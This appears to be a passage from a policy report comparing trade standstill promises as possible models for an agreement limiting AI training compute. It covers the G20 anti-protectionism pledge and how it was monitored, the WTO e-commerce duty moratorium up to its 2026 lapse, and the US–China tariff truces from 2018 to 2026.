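In *What Restraint?*, Evenett (2013) reviewed the first five years of the pledge using nearly 3,800 reports of government measures. According to a summary on VoxEU (2013), CEPR's policy analysis website, G20 members had introduced 1,527 measures that harmed foreign commercial interests by the end of August 2013, and just under 89% of these were still in place.

The review also corrected for late discoveries by comparing years at the same stage of reporting. The team had found 273 harmful G20 measures for 2009 by 19 August 2010, and 335 for 2012 by 19 August 2013, an increase of 23%. Any restraint under the pledge appeared to have weakened over time.

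To test whether the pledge had any effect, the review compared G20 members with the next ten largest trading nations outside the G20 and the EU, which had made no such collective promise. It used six measures:

- the share of all trade-related measures since November 2008 that were harmful;
- the same share since the Los Cabos summit in June 2012;
- the share of harmful measures still in force;
- the share of product categories that harmful measures had ever affected;
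- the share of product categories they still affected;
- the share of harmful measures that were neither tariff increases nor trade remedies, which Evenett calls "murky" protectionism.

The G20 did worse on the first five. Murky measures made up about half of the G20's harmful measures, compared with nearly two-thirds for the other ten countries. An update on VoxEU (2014) found that the gap between the two groups had since widened.

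These figures are hard to reconcile with a strongly binding pledge, but they do not show that it had no effect. G20 governments were at the centre of the financial crisis and could afford larger rescue packages, so without a pledge they might have discriminated even more. The comparison also has no data from before November 2008 to show how the two groups normally behaved. Most of the six measures are proportions, which do not support VoxEU's statement that G20 members raised barriers "more often".

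In *Mend It, Don´t End It*, Evenett, Akman and colleagues counted 6,842 trade-distorting G20 measures from the first summit to March 2018, of which more than 6,000 were still in force. They estimated that over 80% of G20 goods exports faced at least one distortion in foreign markets. Excluding export-related distortions, the figure was 30%.

The 80% figure measures exposure rather than lost sales. A Japanese pump sold in Brazil could count as affected if a rival Chinese manufacturer was eligible for even a small new export tax rebate. The estimate also covers measures by every government in the world, including those that never joined the pledge. It is good evidence that state support had become common in world trade, but it cannot be used to calculate the G20's rate of compliance.

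### Why the verdicts differ

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto rated compliance much higher. Marchyshyn, in *G20 Performance on Trade*, reports average compliance of 68% across 19 trade commitments from 2008 to 2017. Australia scored highest, at 95%, and Argentina lowest, at 39%. The G20 as a whole scored 90% on the 2008 promise not to impose new export restrictions.

That score covers only one of the promises made in Washington, and governments seldom had reason to break it. By June 2010 Global Trade Alert listed 31 export taxes but 183 bailouts and other state aid measures. The group's 68% average also includes commitments that have little to do with a standstill, such as aid to help poorer countries trade, on which the G20 scored 95%. A government could therefore score well while subsidising its own carmakers.

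The two main monitors, the WTO and Global Trade Alert, disagreed about the number of measures as well as which promise to examine. The published version of *Did the protectionist dog bark?* (Wolfe 2011) matched their data from October 2008 to mid-May 2010 and found more measures in the WTO's official reports. For traditional trade policies such as tariffs, quotas and trade remedies, the WTO had 711 measures and Global Trade Alert had 559. For bailouts and stimulus measures, the WTO had 284 and Global Trade Alert had fewer than 200.

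The WTO's longer list does not mean that it found more protectionism, because its 711 entries included measures that made trade easier. Its list of support measures also included some that did not discriminate, such as Canada's injection of funds into its mortgage market, while Wolfe took only red entries from Global Trade Alert. He estimated that more than a third of Global Trade Alert's bailout entries were missing from the WTO's list, even though WTO staff regularly checked the database for measures they had missed.

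Both datasets included a scheme in the Canadian province of Ontario that paid a subsidised price for renewable electricity if producers used enough local equipment. Global Trade Alert rated it red, based on a newspaper story and the province's summary. The WTO report barely mentioned it and listed it as an unverified stimulus measure. Japan questioned the scheme at the WTO and brought a formal dispute in September 2010. Wolfe was still unsure whether it was a protectionist response to the crisis or ordinary industrial policy.

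His main objection is that Global Trade Alert judged governments by what they ought to have done, not by what they had promised. It counted legal anti-dumping investigations and tariff increases below the bound rate as broken promises, although he considers both compatible with the pledge. He also objects to adding up very different measures, since an investigation that may never lead to a duty and a vast stimulus package each count as one entry.

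Suppose a government raises its steel tariff from 5% to 10%, below its bound rate of 20%, and lends a carmaker $1 billion on condition that it closes foreign factories before domestic ones. WTO staff would count the tariff as one new restriction and calculate the value of the steel imports it covered. Before 2017 they might also have listed the loan, unless the government contested it. Global Trade Alert would rate both measures red. By Wolfe's test, the tariff was allowed, and the loan would be a breach only if the government could have done less harm to trade.

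Evenett has the better reading of the pledge on tariffs, because leaders promised not to raise "new barriers" and made no exception for legal ones. Wolfe has the better case on subsidies, because leaders promised only to avoid export support that broke WTO rules and to limit the harm from domestic support. Most of the 80% estimate comes from export incentives, often in tax systems, and Evenett and colleagues acknowledge that the legality of these incentives is disputed.

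Estimates of how much trade the measures covered depend just as heavily on what the monitors include. Wolfe cites official estimates that G20 import restrictions introduced between October 2008 and October 2009 covered about 1% of world imports. Evenett's 2011 paper reports that 15 large discriminatory measures, of kinds that official estimates left out, together affected more than $1.6 trillion of trade, over 10% of world imports in 2008.

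The result of the comparison also depends on its date. Wolfe's data end in May 2010, before the increase that VoxEU reports from 2012. Global Trade Alert also kept finding older measures, while Evenett and colleagues say the official monitors chose not to update their earlier totals. By 2014, Global Trade Alert had 44% more instances of G20 protectionism than the WTO, on what VoxEU calls the cleanest like-for-like comparison.

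### From tariffs to subsidies

All sides agree that there was no general increase in tariffs like that of the 1930s. Besides the pledge, possible explanations include international supply chains and the WTO's own rules. But governments did protect domestic firms by other means. By November 2011, Global Trade Alert had recorded 273 discriminatory bailouts and subsidies, 201 of them for firms outside finance, compared with 188 tariff measures that restricted trade. Tariff increases and trade remedies together made up at most 37% of the protectionist measures in the database.

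Evenett and colleagues calculated the share of G20 goods exports that faced each kind of distortion abroad. The rows overlap because the same product can face several kinds.

| Measures introduced since November 2008 | 2009 | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Export subsidies, including tax incentives | 34.9% | 75.4% |
| Other subsidies, except export credits | 5.4% | 18.8% |
| Export credits | 2.4% | 15.6% |
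| Import tariff increases | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| Public purchasing rules | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Trade remedies | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Any distortion | 40.7% | 80.7% |

Export subsidies were already by far the largest category in 2009. Tariff increases started close to zero and grew about fourteenfold, faster than any kind of subsidy. Governments kept adding both subsidies and tariffs, rather than starting with tariffs and gradually giving them up.

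Whether the pledge caused this choice is less clear. In his 2011 paper, Evenett argues that the financial crisis itself favoured subsidies. Banks had stopped lending, and firms needed cash quickly to pay staff and suppliers. A tariff would have helped them only after customers had switched from imports to domestic goods. A loan or grant worked faster, and the government could attach conditions, such as keeping jobs at home or buying from local suppliers. Many governments would probably have chosen subsidies even without the pledge. Evenett concludes that WTO rules at most changed the mix of protectionism, not the amount, and the same may be true of the pledge.

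The mix still mattered because subsidies were harder to monitor and challenge. In the reports Wolfe studied, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were among seven G20 members that had not notified any stimulus measures. Developing countries complained that bailouts gave an unfair advantage to industries in states that could afford them, but developed countries resisted closer examination. Few firms had reason to object, since a company that criticised a rival's bailout might soon need one.

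Governments had similar reasons to stay quiet. WTO members started only 14 formal disputes in 2009. Evenett suggests that when many governments are breaking the spirit of an agreement, each can ignore the others' measures in return for the same treatment. They may also prefer a narrow definition of protectionism that leaves out most of what they are doing. This would explain how G20 leaders could renew the pledge for years without punishing anyone. But governments may have stayed quiet without any such understanding, because they thought many of the subsidies were legal or necessary.

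Subsidies also proved hard to remove. In September 2015 Brazil proposed cutting a tax refund for exporters, but it reversed the plan a year later. Exporters' organisations said firms receiving the refund accounted for 46% of manufacturing jobs. Other governments also copied discriminatory measures. Evenett and colleagues found that this happened with public purchasing rules after the United States included "Buy American" provisions in its 2009 stimulus package.

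In 2017 the WTO stopped publishing information on general economic support, the category that covered most subsidies. It said that too few governments were supplying or verifying the information for the results to be balanced and credible. The pledge was still in force, but the official monitors no longer reported on the main form of displacement.

Evenett and colleagues wanted the G20 to replace the pledge with a broader one. Leaders would condemn any discriminatory measure unless it fell under a widely accepted exception, was supported by evidence, distorted trade as little as possible and was regularly reviewed. They also wanted official reports to name governments that refused to verify measures on time. A broader pledge would allow fewer workarounds, which are also a problem for a cap on training compute. But the new pledge would depend on information about subsidies that many G20 governments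 had already declined to give.

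## The WTO moratorium on duties on electronic transmissions, from 1998

The WTO's moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions began ten years before the G20 pledge and covered a measure that no government was using, whereas many G20 governments were under pressure to adopt the measures they promised to avoid. In a joint statement of May 1998, reprinted in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1998), the United States and Japan agreed to "adopt a standstill" to keep transmissions duty-free. That month, Raghavan (1998) reported in *Electronic Commerce in the Air Still* that American delegates in Geneva were still gathering support for a WTO version.

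WTO ministers adopted the moratorium on 20 May 1998 in the *Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce*. Members promised to "continue their current practice" of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions, a term they did not define. They also started a work programme on electronic commerce and asked the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, to review the promise before the next conference. Any extension would need consensus, which means that no member present formally objects.

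### How the renewals worked

Ministerial conferences usually take place every two years, and each renewal of the moratorium normally lasted until the next one. Any one member could end the moratorium when the current term ran out by withholding its agreement to renew.

The moratorium's first two lapses occurred because the conferences in Seattle in 1999 and Cancún in 2003 failed over other issues, so ministers adopted no declaration that could renew it. South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024), a brief from an organisation of developing countries, dates the gaps from 4 December 1999 to 13 November 2001 and from 15 September 2003 to 31 July 2004. Both gaps allowed duties, though no member introduced any. ICC's *The WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions* (2025), a factsheet from the International Chamber of Commerce,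 was therefore wrong to warn that a lapse in 2026 would allow digital tariffs "for the first time in history".

Members changed the expiry terms several times, and the details mattered:

| Decision | When the moratorium would end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | At the third conference, unless members extended it | It lapsed when the Seattle conference failed |
| December 2019 | At the twelfth conference, with no calendar date | It lasted until the conference met in June 2022 |
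| June 2022 | At the thirteenth conference, or on 31 March 2024 if the conference was later than that and members had not extended it | Members renewed it in March 2024 |
| March 2024 | At the fourteenth conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever was earlier | It lapsed |

The WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2019) tied the moratorium to the next conference and set no calendar date, so it stayed in force when the pandemic delayed that conference. As opposition grew, members added a calendar date. In 2024 they also dropped any mention of a further extension and agreed that the moratorium "will expire on that date", as the two texts in Digital Watch's *Renewal or beginning of the end of WTO's e-commerce moratorium?* show. Members could still agree on a new moratorium, but the wording gave opponents a stronger argument that the matter was settled.

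The 2024 talks nearly failed, and members reached agreement only minutes before the closing session. India, Indonesia and South Africa opposed another renewal, and Brazil and Pakistan joined them, according to South Centre. Another 58 members proposed an extension, but the United States, which had pushed for the original moratorium, did not join their proposal.

One option WTO members considered was to require an explicit agreement to terminate the moratorium. South Centre points out that this would have reversed the effect of consensus. Under the existing rule a single opponent could end the moratorium, but if ending it required everyone's agreement, a single supporter could keep it in force.

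Members also linked the moratorium to one on non-violation complaints under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and renewed the two together in 2024. In a non-violation complaint, a government argues that another country's measure has deprived it of a benefit it expected from an agreement, even though the measure breaks no rule. A country that makes generic medicines might want protection from such complaints more than the freedom to tax downloads. Pairing the two made a bargain possible, but it also meant a dispute over one could delay the other.

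### Why no member charged the duty

*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (Jose, 2026), explains that members did not adopt the moratorium under any of the agreements that WTO dispute settlement covers. This meant no member could bring a case or retaliate legally over a breach of the moratorium alone, so fear of legal penalties cannot explain why members complied.

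A breach would at least have been as easy to see as any other new tariff, so the detection lag was close to zero.

Governments also had little to gain from cheating. Suppose someone in Kenya buys a game from an American company and downloads it from a server in Ireland. Customs officers would have to decide what the product was, how much it was worth, when it entered Kenya and whether it came from Ireland or the United States. They would also need a way to make the seller or buyer pay. With a shipment of game discs, they can inspect the box and hold it until someone pays the duty. Jose thinks that the moratorium deterred some governments but that these practical difficulties probably mattered more.

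In 1998 few products were traded digitally and no country charged duties on electronic transmissions, so no domestic industry depended on them. Brazilian exporters fought to keep the tax refund that the G20 pledge discouraged, but no group had a similar interest in breaking the moratorium.

The two lapses support this explanation. For almost three years in total, members could have charged duties without breaking even a political promise, and none did. Some may have held back because they expected a renewal, and there was much less digital trade to tax then. But the lapses make it hard to argue that the promise alone prevented duties.

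Indonesia came closest to charging a duty on electronic transmissions. In 2018 it added heading 99.01 to its national tariff for software and other digital goods sent electronically, but set the rate at zero. No other WTO member is known to have done this. Indonesia argued that the moratorium covered only the transmission, not the value of its content, so a duty on the content would have been legal. With the heading in place, the government would only have had to change the rate to introduce a duty later.

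The WTO never ruled on Indonesia's interpretation. Bilateral pressure from the United States won concessions that the moratorium had not. Under a 2025 framework arrangement between the two countries, Indonesia promised to eliminate the tariff lines and suspend the related import declarations. According to an analysis that Jose cites, the United States had been threatening higher tariffs on other trade to get digital commitments from nine trading partners.

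### The dispute over its scope and purpose

India and South Africa set out their objections to the moratorium in a joint paper in 2020. Their concern about its scope was similar to Indonesia's and grew more important as digital trade expanded.

On the narrowest reading, the moratorium covers only the signal, so a country can still charge duties on a downloaded film. Another reading extends it to goods that people once bought in physical form, which India and South Africa grouped as films, printed matter, video games, software, and sound and music. The broadest reading covers everything sent electronically, including online services. Australia, Canada, Japan, the European Union and others favoured a broad scope, arguing that a promise covering only the signal would be almost meaningless because nearly all the value is in the content.

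The broad reading worried governments that had opened few of their service markets to foreign suppliers. WTO members list the services they agree to open, along with any limits. If a country had not agreed to open its market for online accounting, for example, another government might use the moratorium to argue that the country had accepted more competition than it had listed. The EU said the question of customs duties did not arise for services, because services are not subject to them.

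Opponents also wanted to protect new domestic firms. Rich countries can support their technology companies with subsidies and government contracts, but poorer countries often cannot afford to. A duty on foreign software would raise revenue and give local developers time to grow. South Africa made this case at the WTO, calling it digital industrialisation.

Supporters replied that the same duty would raise costs for every local business using foreign software, from farms to banks. They also doubted that most countries had a large enough market to sustain protected firms. ICC added that duties imposed by other countries would harm digital exporters in developing countries.

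Protection could plausibly help software firms in India, with its huge domestic market, but a small country that exports digital services would have more to lose from other countries' duties. This difference helps explain why developing countries never took a common position.

### How much revenue was at stake

South Centre reports an UNCTAD estimate that duties on electronic transmissions could raise more than $10 billion worldwide, 95% of it for developing countries. Several economists, including Andrenelli and López González (2019) in a study for the OECD, reached a less favourable conclusion. Jose summarises their side of the debate as finding that the revenue would probably be limited, that consumption taxes would raise money more efficiently, and that the wider economic harm would probably outweigh any revenue gained.

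How much revenue governments lose under the moratorium depends largely on what counts as a loss. When a reader switches from imported books to an e-reader, the government loses a duty it used to collect. It never collected one on cloud computing subscriptions, so any "loss" there is money it might have raised under a new policy. Jose considers the old duties a small part of the issue and the potential new ones a larger part.

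Revenue estimates also depend on the tariff rate and on how buyers respond. Suppose a country imports $1 billion of downloaded software and entertainment a year. At a bound rate of 20%, the duty would appear to raise $200 million, but at an applied rate of 5% it would raise only $50 million. If the 20% duty reduced purchases by a quarter, revenue would fall to $150 million. If customs could collect the duty on only half of the remaining purchases, the government would receive $75 million, before paying for the collection system.

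A 10% consumption tax on $1 billion of imports and $500 million of domestic sales would raise $150 million if purchases did not change, and it would not favour local firms. This is the strongest argument against relying on customs duties for revenue. But many developing countries lack the administration to collect consumption taxes well. Some have also considered taxes on large digital companies, and the United States has threatened or used trade measures against countries that introduce them.

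More basically, neither side has good data on the trade in question. South Centre observes that the trade's scope and scale remained unclear after more than two decades, and proposes that members list the products covered and publish figures on electronic transmissions. Until they do, the $10 billion figure is best read as an estimate of what might be at stake under particular assumptions, not as revenue governments would have received.

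### The lapse of March 2026

Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 29 March 2026. The United States initially wanted a permanent moratorium, while Brazil and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries each proposed an extension until the next conference. The Third World Network, a campaigning organisation critical of the moratorium, reported that in December India had rejected any extension. By the end of the conference, India and South Africa had softened their positions, and the United States had reduced its demand to an extension of nearly five years.

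The remaining dispute was over how long the moratorium should last. Brazil and Türkiye would accept two years. The United States wanted it to run until the end of 2030, with a review after four years, and argued that businesses needed predictability. In its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the US trade representative's office blamed Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a deal that 164 members supported. Delegates who spoke anonymously to the Third World Network blamed the American negotiating strategy instead.

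Ministers at the conference did not extend either moratorium and sent the drafts to the General Council in Geneva. In the chair's summary, reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), Cameroon's trade minister wrote that members had come "very close" to an agreement but had run out of time. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told delegations that the draft decision was "still missing some important numbers" and that both moratoria would expire at the end of the month.

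The duty moratorium is no longer in force. Türkiye dropped its objection to the proposed extension at the General Council's May meeting, according to the WTO's *General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14* (2026). That left Brazil as the only member holding out for a two-year extension, Kanth (2026) reported in *WTO* in September. The General Council met again on 5 and 6 October without reaching a decision, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described the moratorium as "currently lapsed".

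The moratorium on intellectual property complaints expired too. Kanth reports that in December 2025 the United States, Switzerland and Thailand apparently blocked Colombia's request to extend it. After Yaoundé, the United States indicated it would accept a package containing both moratoria. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue in *Pending the Moratorium* that members still cannot bring such complaints automatically, because ministers must first agree on their scope and procedures. If they are right, this lapse also changed little at first.

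Some governments have made narrower promises to replace the duty moratorium. On 8 May, 19 WTO members began a pledge not to charge duties on one another's electronic transmissions, explicitly including their content. By September the pledge had 25 co-sponsors, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. A separate agreement on electronic commerce would commit its 67 participants to the same rule permanently, but other WTO members are blocking its formal adoption into the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). The United States is not a party to this agreement.

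These promises do not stop a country that has not made them from introducing a duty. Jose did not expect countries to do so immediately, because the practical difficulties remain, but those difficulties could diminish. An African free trade protocol already makes duty-free treatment of digital products depend on where they originate, so its members will have to work out rules for determining origin, which customs services could also use to charge duties.

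### What repeated renewal did to the promise

The moratorium lapsed in 2026 even though Brazil, Türkiye and the United States all supported some kind of extension. Under the consensus rule, failure to agree meant no moratorium, rather than the shorter of the two terms on offer. Each side could hold out because a lapse would do little immediate harm. Because there were no existing duties to remove, the promise had been easy to keep, but renewing it was also less urgent.

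Repeated renewal is risky even when each attempt is likely to succeed. If each renewal independently had a 95% chance of success, the chance of ten in a row would be only about 60%. The real odds also worsened as digital trade grew, because a veto over the moratorium became more valuable in negotiations about other things. When two rivals renew a short truce, as the United States and China later did over tariffs, they need only each other's consent, but either can still demand larger concessions each time.

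Without an expiry date, governments might have refused the moratorium in 1998, when no one knew how large digital trade would become. Regular renewal also gave India, Indonesia and South Africa a way to demand evidence about its effects. But members could have kept these reviews without letting the moratorium lapse by default, for example by extending it automatically for a short period while talks continued. An AI agreement would need such a rule more than the moratorium did, since a developer could have a larger training run ready to start on the day the freeze expired.

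## The US–China tariff truces, 2018–2026

The tariff dispute between the United States and China began in 2018, when the Trump administration put 25% tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods and 10% on another $200 billion. It acted under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs after investigating a country for unfair trade practices. China retaliated with tariffs on about $110 billion of American goods.

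The two governments have since agreed on four truces and one longer deal:

| Arrangement | Main measure held back | Planned length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, December 2018 | A US increase from 10% to 25% on $200 billion of goods | 90 days, then extended with no end date | The US imposed the increase in May 2019 |
| Osaka, June 2019 | New US tariffs on about $300 billion of goods | None stated | Trump announced the tariffs 33 days later |
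| Phase One, January 2020 | US tariffs planned for December 2019 | Purchase targets for two years | China missed the targets and most tariffs stayed |
| Geneva, May 2025 | 24 percentage points of tariff on each side | 90 days, then another 90 | A dispute over export controls nearly ended it |
| Busan, October 2025 | The same 24 points, export controls and port fees | One year, then another two months | In force until 10 January 2027 |

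### Buenos Aires and Osaka

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the first truce over dinner on 1 December 2018, after the G20 summit in Buenos Aires. The US tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods would stay at 10% instead of rising to 25% on 1 January. Negotiators had 90 days to settle American complaints about forced technology transfer, intellectual property and cyber theft. The White House said that China would buy a "very substantial" amount of American goods, but that the two sides had not agreed how much. Chinese officials did not at first mention the 90-day limit.

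China made some early concessions, resuming purchases of American soybeans and suspending an extra 25% tariff on American cars for three months. On the day of the dinner, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Nothing in the truce covered such a case, but the talks continued.

In February 2019 Trump postponed the deadline without setting a new one. On 5 May he announced that the tariff would rise after all, and it did five days later. American negotiators said China had gone back on promises in the draft agreement to change its laws. China's chief negotiator, Liu He, said the two sides still disagreed over removing the existing tariffs and over how much China would buy. The truce ended because of a dispute over this unsigned draft, although China had not broken any tariff promise made in Buenos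 Aires.

China responded with higher tariffs on $60 billion of American goods. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American technology.

The Osaka truce of 29 June was vaguer still. Trump put off tariffs on most of the remaining Chinese imports and said China would buy large amounts of farm goods. On 1 August he announced the tariffs anyway, complaining that China had not made the purchases. The two sides had not agreed on a quantity or date, so neither could show whether China was late.

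### Phase One and its purchase targets

The Phase One agreement, signed on 15 January 2020, set numerical targets in place of vague promises. China agreed to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. The extra purchases included $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products. China also made commitments on intellectual property, technology transfer and access for financial firms.

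In return, the United States dropped the tariffs planned for December 2019 and halved a 15% tariff on about $120 billion of goods. It kept 25% tariffs on $250 billion. The agreement's text did not include the American tariff cuts, so China had no contractual right to them.

Officials of the two governments would judge compliance themselves. A complaint would go from working officials to deputies and then to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice-premier. If they could not settle it, the complaining government could suspend an obligation or impose a penalty that it considered proportionate. The other government could not retaliate against a step taken in good faith. If it thought the step was taken in bad faith, its remedy was to withdraw from the agreement.

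This procedure gave the complainant far more power than the Uruguay Round's Surveillance Body had. It was also one-sided in practice, because China had most of the obligations.

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought 58% of what it had committed to buy, and none of the extra $200 billion. It reached 83% of the target for farm goods but only 37% for energy. The pandemic cut travel and disrupted trade, and Boeing's best-selling aircraft was grounded for much of 2020. But the targets were very ambitious even before the pandemic. A government can also lower a tariff more reliably than it can make thousands of companies buy particular goods.

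Annual targets also delay any finding of a breach, because a buyer who is behind in June can promise to catch up by December. The purchase period ended in 2021 without the United States imposing a penalty under the agreement. By October 2025, the unmet targets were useful mainly as a reason for new tariffs. That month, less than a week before the Busan summit, the US trade representative's office opened a Section 301 investigation into China's compliance.

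### Geneva and London

Both sides are still suspending the 24% tariff that dates from April 2025. That month Trump, back in office, announced a 34% "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods, and China matched it. Further rounds raised both rates to 125%. The United States also charged 20% over China's role in the supply of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, which brought its total new tariffs to 145%.

On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, the two governments announced that they would cut their rates by 115 percentage points:

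- They cancelled the 91 points added after the first exchange.
- They suspended 24 of the original 34 points for 90 days.
- They kept the other 10 points in force.

US tariffs on Chinese goods fell from 145% to 30%, including the fentanyl tariff, and Chinese tariffs on US goods fell from 125% to 10%. Either side could easily restore the 24 percentage points it had suspended, because the orders imposing them had not been repealed.

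China also agreed to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The most important was a licensing requirement for seven rare earths, metals used to make strong magnets for cars, missiles and computer drives. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It issued licences slowly after Geneva, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

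China also had a complaint, about US export controls. The day after the Geneva announcement, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. The US government then restricted sales to China of chip design software, aircraft engine technology and ethane, a raw material for plastics. On 30 May Trump said that China had "totally violated" the agreement.

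Both sides had kept their tariff promises. China could say it was still processing licence applications, and the United States could say the Geneva statement did not mention its export controls. A deliberate delay in licensing is harder to detect than a refusal because it can look like ordinary bureaucracy for weeks.

Negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June and agreed on how to carry out the Geneva terms. China would approve rare-earth exports, and the United States would lift its latest restrictions. This was the first time the bargain had included American export controls. In August the two sides extended the tariff suspension by another 90 days, to 10 November.

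### The autumn of 2025 and Busan

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to any company at least half-owned by organisations on its restricted lists. American officials wanted to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. China saw the rule as a large new restriction introduced during a truce.

China answered on 9 October with much broader controls on rare earths. From December, some foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export products, even to third countries, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff from 1 November, and both governments began charging fees on each other's ships. Even then, neither side restored the suspended 24 percentage points of tariffs.

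Officials worked out a settlement in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi confirmed it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China would resume buying soybeans and suspend its new rare-earth controls for a year, while the United States would cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points. Reuters judged in *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* (The Star, 2025) that the deal broadly restored the position before the April 2025 escalation. That assessment was generous, because China's April licensing rules were still in place.

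The United States cut its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10%. According to Fortune (2025), this lowered the average US tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, although GZERO Media's *The gaps in the Trump-Xi trade truce* (2025) put the new average at 45%. The United States also suspended its higher reciprocal tariffs until 10 November 2026 but kept the 10% reciprocal rate, according to a White House summary cited in FashionUnited's *US government suspends additional tariffs on China until end of 2026*.

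The Busan truce covered more kinds of measures than the Geneva truce had. The lists below come from gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026) and Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

| China suspended | The United States suspended |
|---|---|
| A 24% additional tariff on American goods | A 24% additional tariff on Chinese goods |
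| Export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies | The extension of export controls to affiliates of listed companies |
| Special port fees on US-linked ships and an inquiry into shipping supply chains | Port fees and other measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries |
| Restrictions on 27 American companies and sanctions on five US-linked units of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean | |

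A government can keep some control over trade even after suspending a restriction. Sixteen of the 27 American companies are on China's export control list. Ma reports that Chinese firms must still apply for a licence to sell them goods with military uses, although the commerce ministry promises to approve applications that meet its requirements. The ministry could slow this trade without formally ending the suspension.

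### The Supreme Court ruling and the September extension

Trump told reporters after Busan that the two sides would renegotiate every year and that he expected the deal to be "very routinely extended", according to the Taipei Times (2025). A US Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 made the first renewal less routine than he had expected. The court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump had used for his 2025 tariffs, did not authorise them. The ruling removed the legal basis for the American tariffs at the centre of the truce, both active and suspended, but did not affect China's tariffs.

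The administration introduced temporary tariffs, due to expire on 24 July, and opened Section 301 investigations to justify permanent replacements. Barbara Weisel, a former US trade negotiator, writes in *Post U.S.-China Summit* (2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, that China said it understood American tariffs would go up again, but not above the levels in the truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China would accept a return to earlier levels, and said the administration was "not in a rush" to extend the truce.

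Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May without extending the truce, China Briefing reports. Bessent announced an extension on 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, but only from 10 November to 10 January 2027. He wanted to see whether the two sides could do "a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China's commerce ministry similarly said that both sides could use the time to evaluate the existing arrangement and consider the next steps, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

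Companies relied on a political promise to extend the suspensions for almost seven weeks before officials gave it legal effect. The United States issued some of its extension notices on Friday 6 November, and China announced its own on Monday 9 November, one day before the suspensions would have ended. China kept its 24% tariff suspended and its 10% tariff in force.

### The Board of Trade

The Beijing summit also created a US–China Board of Trade, in which officials negotiate over tariffs, purchases and other barriers. Its first task was to choose about $30 billion of "non-sensitive" imports on each side for tariff cuts. In this small rollback, unlike in the Uruguay Round's, each government makes its cuts in return for cuts of roughly equal value.

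The two lists are equal in import value but not in the number of products they cover. China's has 1,619 tariff lines, the product categories that customs officers use, and includes beef, dairy, corn and wheat. The American list has only 77, including toys and holiday decorations. Each list covered about $30 billion of imports in 2024, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months*. More than 90% of the items on each list would become exempt from all the additional tariffs, leaving only the ordinary rate that applies to most countries.

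Unlike Phase One, the arrangement does not require any purchases. The governments would lower the tariffs and let companies respond, so compliance would be easy to check from the tariff schedule. But China has separately promised to buy $17 billion of farm goods, according to the White House, and its list seems designed to help it do so.

The board held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Its agricultural working group had not yet met, and the tariff cuts were not yet in force. On 26 November a spokesman for China's commerce ministry urged Washington to speed up its internal procedures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

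### What each side says the other has broken

The main American complaint concerns farm purchases. In September Bessent said that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on a separate pledge for other farm products. Two months later, China was still on track for soybeans but had delivered "only a fraction" of the rest, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Rare-earth shipments also remained far below their level before the 2025 escalation.

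Trade figures support the complaint about farm goods. In the first nine months of 2026, China imported $11.8 billion of American farm produce, while its own farm exports to the United States rose 11% to $8.22 billion. Yicai Global reported that total farm trade between the two countries fell 8.1%, which implies that American farm sales to China fell about 18%. China could meet its soybean pledge for the year and still buy less from American farmers overall.

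China complains mostly about new American restrictions on technology, investment and biotechnology. A rule further limiting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Busan arrangement had suspended one named export control rule but left the United States free, at least formally, to write others.

The largest dispute is over tariffs meant to replace those the court struck down. On 25 November USTR found that 14 economies, including China, had burdened American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a tariff of up to 20% on most Chinese goods. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) explains that officials would count an existing Section 301 duty over forced labour towards the 20% ceiling. If that duty were 12%, the new one could add at most 8 points. Some goods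 would face a ceiling of 10%, and goods on the American $30 billion list would be exempt.

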